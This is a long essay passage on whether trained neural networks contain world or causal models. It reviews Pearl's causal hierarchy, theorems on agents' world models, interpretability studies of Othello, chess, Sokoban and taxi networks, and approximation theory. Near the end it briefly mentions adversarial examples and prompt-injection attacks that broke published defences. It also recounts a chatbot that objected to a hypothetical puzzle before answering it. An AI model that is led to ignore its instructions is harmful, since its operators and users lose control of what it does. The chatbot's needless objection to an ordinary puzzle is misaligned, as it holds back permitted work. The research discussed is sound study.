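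In an interview quoted in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, Pearl himself places reinforcement learning slightly lower, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn by playing that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In his view, it can't infer anything from this about a third move it hasn't tried, or predict the result of combining two actions it has only tried separately. His point about combinations is strong, because two medicines that each help may be dangerous together. His point about untried moves fits a program that keeps a separate table entry for each move. But a neural network uses the same weights for all moves, so its experience with some moves changes its estimates for others. These estimates can be good, but the data don't guarantee it.

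Records of other people's actions are not experiments either. Engineers often train a network to imitate the recorded actions of human experts, which is called behaviour cloning. Suppose they train one on the doctors in the drug example, but the records leave out the symptom the doctors looked at. The network can then learn only that doctors treat 29 per cent of their patients. If it treats a random 29 per cent, about 36 per cent of all patients will survive, compared with 44 per cent under the doctors.

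Text is different again, because a sentence can state that barometers don't cause storms. For this reason Pearl, in the same interview (first published in Amstat News in 2023), no longer applied the ladder's restrictions to language models. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out getting answers about interventions from associations alone, but text contains much more than associations. Critics therefore can't use the theorem on its own to show that language models lack causal knowledge.

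Pearl remains unenthusiastic about language models. In a 2024 episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he said that they copy causal models from the people who wrote the text, which isn't the same as learning them from data. He described the result as a "salad of associations" among these borrowed models and said he doesn't know how the salad works.

He prefers to test it with a small puzzle. A captain signals, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner still be dead if the first rifleman had not fired? Yes, because the second rifleman also fired. The chatbot he tried began by objecting that shooting people is illegal in California. It answered correctly only after he had repeatedly spelled out assumptions that already followed from the story.

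That was one conversation with a model from 2024, and copying seems a weaker objection than Pearl suggests. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer read it or heard it from someone, and they can still use the knowledge. The five-step argument depends more on whether a language model can discover causes that nobody has written down.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) describes an experiment in which adults and language models had to find out which objects made a device respond, choosing for themselves what to test. Sometimes any one of the right objects was enough, and sometimes the device needed several at once. Some of the best models came close to human accuracy, though they often chose less efficient tests. The task was harder for them, as it was for the human participants, when the device needed several objects. So at least some language models can learn from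 interventions they choose, in a small and artificial setting.

### What a capable agent must have learned

The causal hierarchy theorem shows what the data leave undetermined. Another approach is to ask what a system must have learned to have the abilities it has. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals.

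Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. At each step it observes the current state and picks one of at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The theorem concerns goals made up of sequences of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step". A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes a competent agent, whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, for example, the agent is at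 least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

Richens and colleagues show that an outsider who watches only this agent's choices can work out the probability P of any transition from one state to another. The estimate differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Together, these estimates form a world model. The proof does not depend on how engineers built or trained the agent, so it also covers agents produced by model-free training.

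The proof works by offering the agent either-or choices. Suppose the icy robot, now trained on longer goals, can also honk or flash its lights. An outsider gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- Honk first, then try ten times to drive from square 3 to square 4, and succeed at most k times.
- Flash first, then make the same ten attempts, and succeed more than k times.

The robot can't influence how an attempt turns out, so its only real decision is the first action, which reveals the option it is going for. If k is 7, the probability of more than seven successes is 0.68, so a good robot flashes. But if k is 8, the probability of more than eight successes is only 0.38, so it honks. The outsider raises k one step at a time, sees the robot switch to honking at 8 out of 10, and estimates that driving forward works with probability 0.8.

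An imperfect robot may switch at a slightly wrong number, but only where the two options are about equally likely. If it switched elsewhere, it would fall short of the competence the theorem assumes. More attempts give a more precise estimate and require deeper goals, since N attempts correspond to a depth of 2N + 1.

### How accurate the world model has to be

With n = 51 (25 attempts) and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error for a transition with P = 0.5 is about 0.105, so such an agent can't treat an even chance as a one-in-four chance.

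For a rare transition, with P = 0.01, the error limit is smaller, at about 0.021, but this is still about twice the probability itself, so the estimate may be zero. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that the transition happens one time in a hundred. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for this transition, the agent would have to be competent at goals with about 22,000 subgoals. This matters for safety because many of the events people most want a system to anticipate are rare.

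Depth can also make up for a low rate of success. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the error for P = 0.5 can be as large as 0.32 at depth 51, but is at most 0.032 at depth 5,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its world if it can sometimes complete very long tasks.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the method's average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though the agents did worse than the theorem requires and failed some goals completely. However, these agents planned using an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that outsiders can recover a model that is there, but the claim that model-free training must also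 produce one rests on the proof.

The recovered model is also less than a full causal model. It covers the effects of the agent's actions, which is knowledge about interventions. But if two parts of the world change at the same moment, and the agent can never change one of them separately, it may not need to know which affects the other. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that agents do need a causal model to adapt to a large enough range of changes in their environment. An agent therefore needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals in one environment than to adapt when the environment changes.

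### Short-sighted agents, chance and hidden states

The theorem yields nothing useful for agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better. An agent that only has to reach some state at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. If all actions worked equally well, the same choices would be best whether they always succeeded or almost never did.

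This null result limits what one can learn from watching an agent, but it doesn't necessarily limit what the agent contains. The original icy robot's table held all the probabilities, but the robot pursued only immediate goals, so its choices would not have revealed those probabilities.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the new proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The estimates are also less accurate. With the same 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error rises from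 about 0.105 to 0.19.

The extension to hidden states holds even in a world where all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can meet them by moving at random for as long as it takes, without noticing that it has succeeded, so it only needs to get the first choice between the two options right. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in such a world could be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden states. A deadline or a penalty for slowness might also undo the result.

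Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at goals with two alternatives. For agents that never act at random, the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

These results do not apply directly to a network that labels X-rays, since it does not pursue goals over many steps. Nor has anyone shown that a chatbot working on long tasks meets the theorem's conditions, since the real world is not a short list of states with fixed probabilities. But the results make it hard to maintain that systems from model-free training must lack a world model. At least in worlds that do have a short list of states and fixed probabilities, any agent that can reach a wide range of distant goals must have a world model in the theorem's sense.

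### What an agent's choices leave open about its workings

That sense is weak. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show whether the agent plans with a world model, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Someone who learned which bets a bookmaker accepts could work out the odds in the same way, but not whether the bookmaker had calculated them or memorised a list of acceptable bets. Similarly, one agent might store probabilities and calculate with them, while another might store a long list of goals with the right first action for each. If the two agents made the same choices, an outsider would recover the same world model from both.

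The difference could matter a lot when the world changes. If the ice melts, an agent that calculates with a stored probability could correct that one number and choose well for every goal that depends on it, while an agent with a list would have to change each affected entry separately. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, researchers need white-box evidence, such as experiments that look for world models in a network's internal activity.

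## Evidence on whether trained networks contain models of their subject

The third premise, that a network fits its data without a model of what produces them, still has defenders. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel wrote in a recent preprint that artificial neural networks "can only but provide correlations". The blogger kripken replied in an essay that large enough networks can in principle carry out any computation. A network trained on chess might memorise positions, calculate a few moves ahead, or do something nobody has thought of. Researchers have to look inside it to find out which.

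### Probes and interventions

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the information from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the information.

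Training a probe to read a fact from a network's activations gives only weak evidence that the network has a world model. Even if the network just copied its input into its activations, a powerful enough probe could itself work out any fact that follows from that input. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which preserves some of its input but has learned nothing, and compare the results.

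A network may compute an answer internally but not use it in its output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes tests of eight language models on questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe was at least 96.9% accurate at finding the answer supported by the evidence in the question. In the DeepSeek model, the probe was 97.5% accurate, but only 47.5% of the model's own answers were right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

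An intervention tests whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Researchers change the activations to encode a different state, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match. For example, if a navigation network's activations encode a taxi's location as Broadway, changing them to encode Fifth Avenue should make the network output turns that are possible from Fifth Avenue.

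### A game board in a network that saw only moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran both tests on a network they called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid. A new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips something. The network learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board, such as the fact that C5 lies next to C4.

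After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained a network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

A probe with its own layer of neurons then read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. For the intervention, the researchers took 1,000 positions, altered the activations to change one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, whereas its original predictions would have contained 2.68 when judged against the altered board. The method worked equally well for boards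 that no legal game could reach. Memorised correlations can hardly explain this, because no training game contained such a board.

Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The network represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, roles that swap every turn, rather than as black or white. With these categories, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, and the researchers could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. A probe may therefore fail only because its designers guessed wrong about how the network categorizes its subject.

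The network's internal model of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and its model of the board becomes less accurate. By then an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules may be good enough. The network still uses its model of the board, since changing the model still changes the predictions, but it probably uses shortcuts as well.

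### Look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT represents the current state of the board. A network could also represent what will happen after its next move, which is more useful for choosing one. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search, in which ordinary code tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers, and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

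The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate from h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace one square's activations at a time with those from a slightly different position.

Disturbing the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the one where the two positions differed, had a smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

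The researchers also found a link that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such links between squares, but in over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one alone was enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though this depended heavily on the position.

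Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solves, so they showed that it can look ahead, but not that looking ahead always determines its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined its failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). They applied the network's final output step to the activations of each earlier layer to see which move it would have output if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move.

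Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. But the late layers increasingly favour safe moves, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations away from caution, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The training objective favoured the correct moves, since Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its search, and on these puzzles the search gives the correct move 93% of the weight on average. The network had found the right answer by a sound method, but its preference for safe moves, which presumably serves it well in ordinary games, overrode that answer.

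### Planning after model-free training

Leela's network learned from a search that was supplied with the rules of chess, so it is not a clean test of model-free training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained without such a search. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle can't be solved. The network learned from 250 million steps of play and was given no model for predicting what its moves would do.

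For each square of the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the network wait five turns before moving, the routes predicted its moves more accurately. The board had not changed during the wait, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation.

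They then designed levels with a short and a long path for the player. The network normally takes the short one. When they altered the last layer's activations to mark the short path as unused and point towards the long one, the network took the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. A similar intervention on a box's route succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes, but in only 56.2% when applied to the first layer.

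Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning in a network of the same type down to its weights. Some groups of activations, which they call path channels, each map the grid for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it.

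The weights that extend a path encode where a move leads, so they form part of a model of how the game changes. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier turns, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

The researchers used this understanding to get the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 grids, to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found that earlier probes had relied partly on activations that only correlated with the plan. Altering the path channels changed the player's moves more reliably than altering what the probes had picked out.

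Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't show whether a capable agent uses its world model to choose its actions. The Sokoban network does, at least partly. Its design may partly explain this, since its activations are laid out in a grid like the game's. Bush and colleagues found similar planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they don't know whether networks in general learn to plan.

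### Planning and space in language models

Language models deal with a far larger subject, and researchers have found only pieces of the models of it that they may contain. In 2025 Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in that word.

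This was a close study of a few examples in one model. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used simpler methods on many models. Altering a model's activations in advance could change which rhyme it produced or how it answered a question. Such experiments show that a language model can prepare for a word it has not yet written. However, choosing a rhyme takes much less knowledge of the world than predicting what a medicine will do.

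There is also some evidence that language models represent how objects are arranged in space. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that reads these arrangements from a model's activations. The probe works in four languages and on more natural sentences than those it was trained on. Changing activations in the middle layers along the directions the probe identifies makes the model more or less likely to choose the correct word, so the model uses at least some of this spatial information.

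### The Manhattan taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues presented the best-known evidence against world models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of turns, such as north, north-east, east, and trained networks to predict the next turn. The city's map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks proposed a possible turn nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route, and a probe could read the taxi's position from their activations.

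Vafa and colleagues argued that these tests are easy to pass. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full, yet it contains no model of the board. Choosing legal moves is harder in Othello, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer network does so about 95% of the time.

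Vafa and colleagues' stricter tests look at whole sequences. The network should accept the same continuations after two routes if they end at the same intersection, and different continuations if they don't. The taxi networks did poorly. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Navigation also broke down when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

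In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the most accurate of the taxi networks, which had trained on random routes. For two years before that, the taxi networks had looked like a clear case of good predictions without a good model. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also altered the activations to represent the taxi as next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could check, the network's next turn then took the taxi to the destination in at least one test.

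The network's map of streets was less complete. In one test, the researchers activated an intersection, supplied a turn, and checked which intersections became more active. The correct one ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A different test, using probes, gave 89.2%. The map is good, but Beckmann and colleagues' description of it as "highly faithful" seems generous for the streets.

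Researchers traced most of the network's errors to the way it stores the taxi's position. At each step it has 1,600 activations to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so it can't reserve one for each. Instead, each intersection has its own pattern across many activations, and these patterns overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm when the signal for the true position is strong, but when that signal is weak, a different intersection can become the most active. The network may then propose a turn that is possible at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

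The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the situations in training were like this, compared with 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Detours also lead the taxi into these unfamiliar situations. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

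These results also cast doubt on one of the stricter tests. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The activations encoded the correct, shared position in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures reflected the network's poor handling of long and unusual rides, not an error in encoding where the two routes ended.

As originally observed, the network made an illegal turn in about a quarter of the rides with forced detours, so anyone who wants a reliable navigator would be right to reject it. But its map is fairly good, and its errors come mainly from losing track of where the taxi is on it, so a different design may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task.

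### Good predictions from partial or fragmented knowledge

Other negative results have held up better. In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, but its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The forces fitted other laws, which differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

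The result resembles Pearl's example of the Babylonian astronomers, but the network may still have had some model of orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and someone who knows the ellipse can predict a planet's next position without knowing about the force. Training on positions rewards whatever predicts positions, so it does little to favor learning a deeper law that would matter only for other tasks.

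Language models add, subtract, multiply and divide using collections of heuristics instead of a general algorithm, according to Sandmann and colleagues' summary of a study by Nikankin and colleagues. Some neurons might favour answers between 150 and 180, for example, and others answers that end in 8. Together these leave only 158, 168 and 178, and further rules narrow the choice. Each rule captures something true about numbers, but a collection of rules can fail on problems that the method taught in school would solve. Networks do not always learn arithmetic this way. Small networks trained only on clock-face addition can learn a single general method.

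Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that gradient training tends to leave related features split up and unrelated ones mixed together, even when a network's output is perfect. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved networks often altered the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening the skull's mouth. The same kind of change in the trained networks usually just distorted the picture.

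For large networks this remains a hypothesis, and the Othello and Sokoban results count against a sweeping version of it. A network trained on one fixed picture does not need to represent mouths in general, whereas Othello-GPT had to handle millions of different boards. Variety in the training data may force a network to represent what the examples share. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes that most tasks studied so far are too complex to show which patterns in the data produce which internal models.

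### How much of the third premise survives

The third premise is false as a claim about all networks. Othello-GPT represents the board almost perfectly for most of a game, and the Sokoban network learned part of a model of how its moves change the puzzle through model-free training. The best cases are small worlds with fixed rules, where researchers know the true state and can check whether the network represents it. Even there, networks tend to represent the locations of things more accurately than how one state leads to another. The taxi network, for example, represents intersections more accurately than the streets between them. In language models, researchers have demonstrated isolated pieces of a model of the subject, and no one has shown how complete the rest is.

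Pearl's complaint that networks lack a model of cause and effect is harder to test with games. Othello-GPT learned from records alone, which is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the moves in its training games were random, as in an experiment, and the list of moves completely determines the board. No hidden cause could influence both the moves and their results. Such hidden causes are common in hospital records, so success at Othello is no reason to expect a network trained on those records to learn what a drug does.

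The fourth premise, that a network matches the intended behaviour only where training tested it, now needs a justification other than the lack of a model. The taxi network has a fairly good map but still fails on unfamiliar rides because it loses track of where it is. Leela's network finds winning sacrifices but then plays safer moves. A model of the subject makes success in new situations possible, but the network must also keep the model up to date and use it to choose its output, and training may not have tested either ability in the situations that matter.

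## What it means for a network to be an approximation

The five-step argument concludes that a network is at best an approximation to its intended goal. An approximation matches its target to within some error, so this conclusion means little without the size of the error, how it was measured and on which inputs. Some errors are too small to change any answer. This assumes that someone has already specified the target. Specifying the wrong target is a separate mistake, which a closer approximation won't correct.

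### The universal approximation theorem

Textbooks often introduce neural networks as function approximators and cite a theorem that several mathematicians proved independently around 1989. It concerns networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, endpoints included, and any error above zero, some network of this kind with enough neurons matches the function to within that error for every input in the range.

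A network of ten neurons can approximately square any number x from 0 to 1. Each neuron computes one of the values x, x − 0.1, x − 0.2 and so on up to x − 0.9, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 0.1 times the first neuron's value plus 0.2 times each of the others. The graph of this output is ten straight segments that closely follow the curve of x². For x = 0.25, the network outputs 0.065 instead of 0.0625, and this error of 0.0025 is the largest anywhere in the range. A hundred neurons could reduce the largest error to 0.000025, but no finite number could remove it, because straight segments can't form a curve.

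The theorem puts no useful limit on how many neurons a task may need. It also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range. For x = 10, for example, the ten-neuron network outputs 18.1 instead of 100. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. As Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) point out in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, this doesn't establish whether gradient training can find them.

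The universal approximation theorem shows that a network's largest error can be made arbitrarily small. Despite its name, it does not show that networks can only approximate. A small enough error is often as good as none. For example, if the right answer is always 0 or 1 and a network's output is never off by more than 0.4, rounding the output gives the right answer every time.

### Where the error comes from

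A network can miss its target for three reasons: no setting of its weights would hit the target, the training data fit other targets equally well, or training fails to find good weights that do exist. The ten-neuron network has the first problem. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) deals with all three. The researchers trained small networks to do arithmetic much as a pupil does on squared paper. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there and may move to a neighbouring square. It learned from records of a hand-written program doing the same job. The records showed what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

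A network of fixed size and limited precision can't store numbers of unlimited length, just as a pupil can't add thousand-digit numbers without writing anything down. Papazov and colleagues prove that networks of this type can carry out any algorithm if they have a grid that grows as needed, like a pupil with enough squared paper.

The second problem remains. A faulty rule for binary addition can be constructed that matches the correct method step by step for all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Records of short sums can't distinguish the two rules, however many there are. Even so, in five of six training set-ups with networks large enough to hold the faulty rule, the trained networks correctly added the longest numbers tested. Nobody yet knows why gradient training favours the general rule here, though part of the reason may be that the faulty rule is slightly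 more complicated, with 14 internal states instead of 11.

The third problem appeared when they tried decimal arithmetic with a version of the network whose internal numbers are probabilities. They had proved that this version can represent the correct method, but they could not get it to fit even small sets of decimal examples. Their ordinary version learned decimal arithmetic.

### Average and worst-case error

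The rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year is wrong for only two of the 201 years from 1900 to 2100, so it is 99% accurate over that range. If someone applies the same rule only to the century years from 1700 to 2100, it is wrong for four of the five. Researchers call this kind of change in inputs distribution shift. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which inputs it covers.

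Gradient training usually lowers an average error, so it puts little pressure on a network to get rare cases right. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, learned binary arithmetic and then handled random numbers 100 times longer than those it had trained on. As Papazov and colleagues recount, later tests found that it failed on sums with long carries, which random sums seldom contain. A carry passes unchanged through a place only if one number has a 1 there and the other has a 0, which happens half the time. The chance of this happening in 20 given places in a row is about one in a million.

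For this reason, Papazov and colleagues also tested their networks on problems with numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 999 + 999. A network had to make every move correctly on these problems as well as on those with random numbers.

### Approximate weights, exact answers

An approximation inside a network can produce an exact result. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, labelled 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then worked out how it did the addition.

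The network represents each number as a position on a circle. At frequency 14, for instance, each step from one number to the next means 14/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers, a and b, then amounts to adding their turns, which the network does with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. To score a candidate answer c, it turns back by c and measures how close it is to the starting point:

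score(c) = cos( 2π × 14 × (a + b − c) / 113 )

If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the rotation is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. But if c is off by 8, the rotation ends 112/113 of a turn from the start, and the score is 0.998. The right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher, so a small error in the scores could put a wrong candidate first.

The network therefore adds up scores at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong candidate may score well at one frequency, but it scores badly at others. If all five count equally, the results are as follows:

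| Candidate | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 2.59 |

No other wrong candidate scores higher than 2.59, so the margin is now about 2.4. Every score could be off by as much as 1.2 in either direction, and the right answer would still come first.

The real network gives the frequencies somewhat different weights, and its scores only roughly match the formula's predictions. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one part of the network with simplified formulas, its accuracy did not change. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so much of what the formula doesn't explain was noise.

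The network also made no mistakes on the pairs it hadn't trained on, which we can work out from its average loss of 0.00000024 on these roughly 8,900 pairs. A wrong answer means the right one got a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least 0.69. A single such mistake would have raised the average to about 0.00008, more than 300 times the actual figure.

The network memorised its training pairs before it learned this method. At first it got most other pairs wrong, and it learned to answer them only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Networks trained without a penalty on large weights, or something similar, never did more than memorise. Both solutions fitted the training pairs, but the penalty favoured the general one.

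McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explained why this kind of solution tolerates so much error in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above 0.4 on a clock with 113 hours. With a million hours, 12 frequencies give at least the same chance of a margin above 1.2. Networks can learn to use a single frequency, but they rarely do.

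*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) examines the individual neurons of a simpler network. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but the neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancel when the network adds their signals. The network is therefore much more accurate than a single neuron would suggest.

### Algorithms that training can learn exactly

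The clock network is exact on a finite list of pairs. Back de Luca and colleagues proved that, under strict conditions, gradient training can also learn some general methods exactly: binary addition, binary multiplication, and an instruction from which programmers can build any program. Their method learns to add any two 10-bit numbers, about a million possible pairs, from 40 examples.

Each example shows one small step of a sum, such as adding two bits. When the network is given a new sum, the examples that match it push each output bit towards the right value, and some of the others push slightly the wrong way. For binary addition, each output bit is correct as long as fewer than four examples interfere, and at most one does.

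The proof applies to infinitely wide networks. It requires averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks and rounding the result after every step. Even then, it guarantees exact answers only with high probability. The researchers must also break the method into steps and encode the examples so that they don't overlap. Longer numbers require new training. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to methods such as finding shortest routes on a map, provided each place has a limited number of connections.

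Papazov and colleagues extracted a short list of rules from each of several trained networks and proved that the rules carry out addition or multiplication correctly for numbers of any length. One network with 4,335 parameters learned from 75 records to run other programs, and the rules extracted from it provably run any program written in the right format.

These proofs cover the extracted rules. To apply them to the networks, the researchers have to assume that a network keeps following the rules on inputs they haven't tried. For one type of network, this means that its internal numbers never drift far enough to erase the right action's lead over the next best, which is the same kind of margin as in the clock network. Their experiments support the assumption, but they haven't proved it.

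### Adversarial examples

For most tasks nobody has such a proof, and a network can get an input wrong even when it is nearly identical to one the network gets right. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel pictures by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

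Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the combined effect of many tiny changes. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 changes each term by 0.001. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.1. But someone who knows the weights can choose changes that all move the total in the same direction, shifting it by 10. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Any weighted sum of many inputs has this weakness, so simple linear models have it too.

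Defending against these attacks has proved difficult. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and wholly or partly broke seven. Training on adversarial examples helps, but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On a standard test with small images, the best networks of 2024 still got about a quarter of the attacked images wrong.

Attackers can similarly write prompts that make language models ignore their instructions. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities broke 12 published defences against such prompts, most of them in over 90% of attempts. At least until then, good average performance had not protected models against attackers searching for the worst case.

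### Getting easy questions right every time

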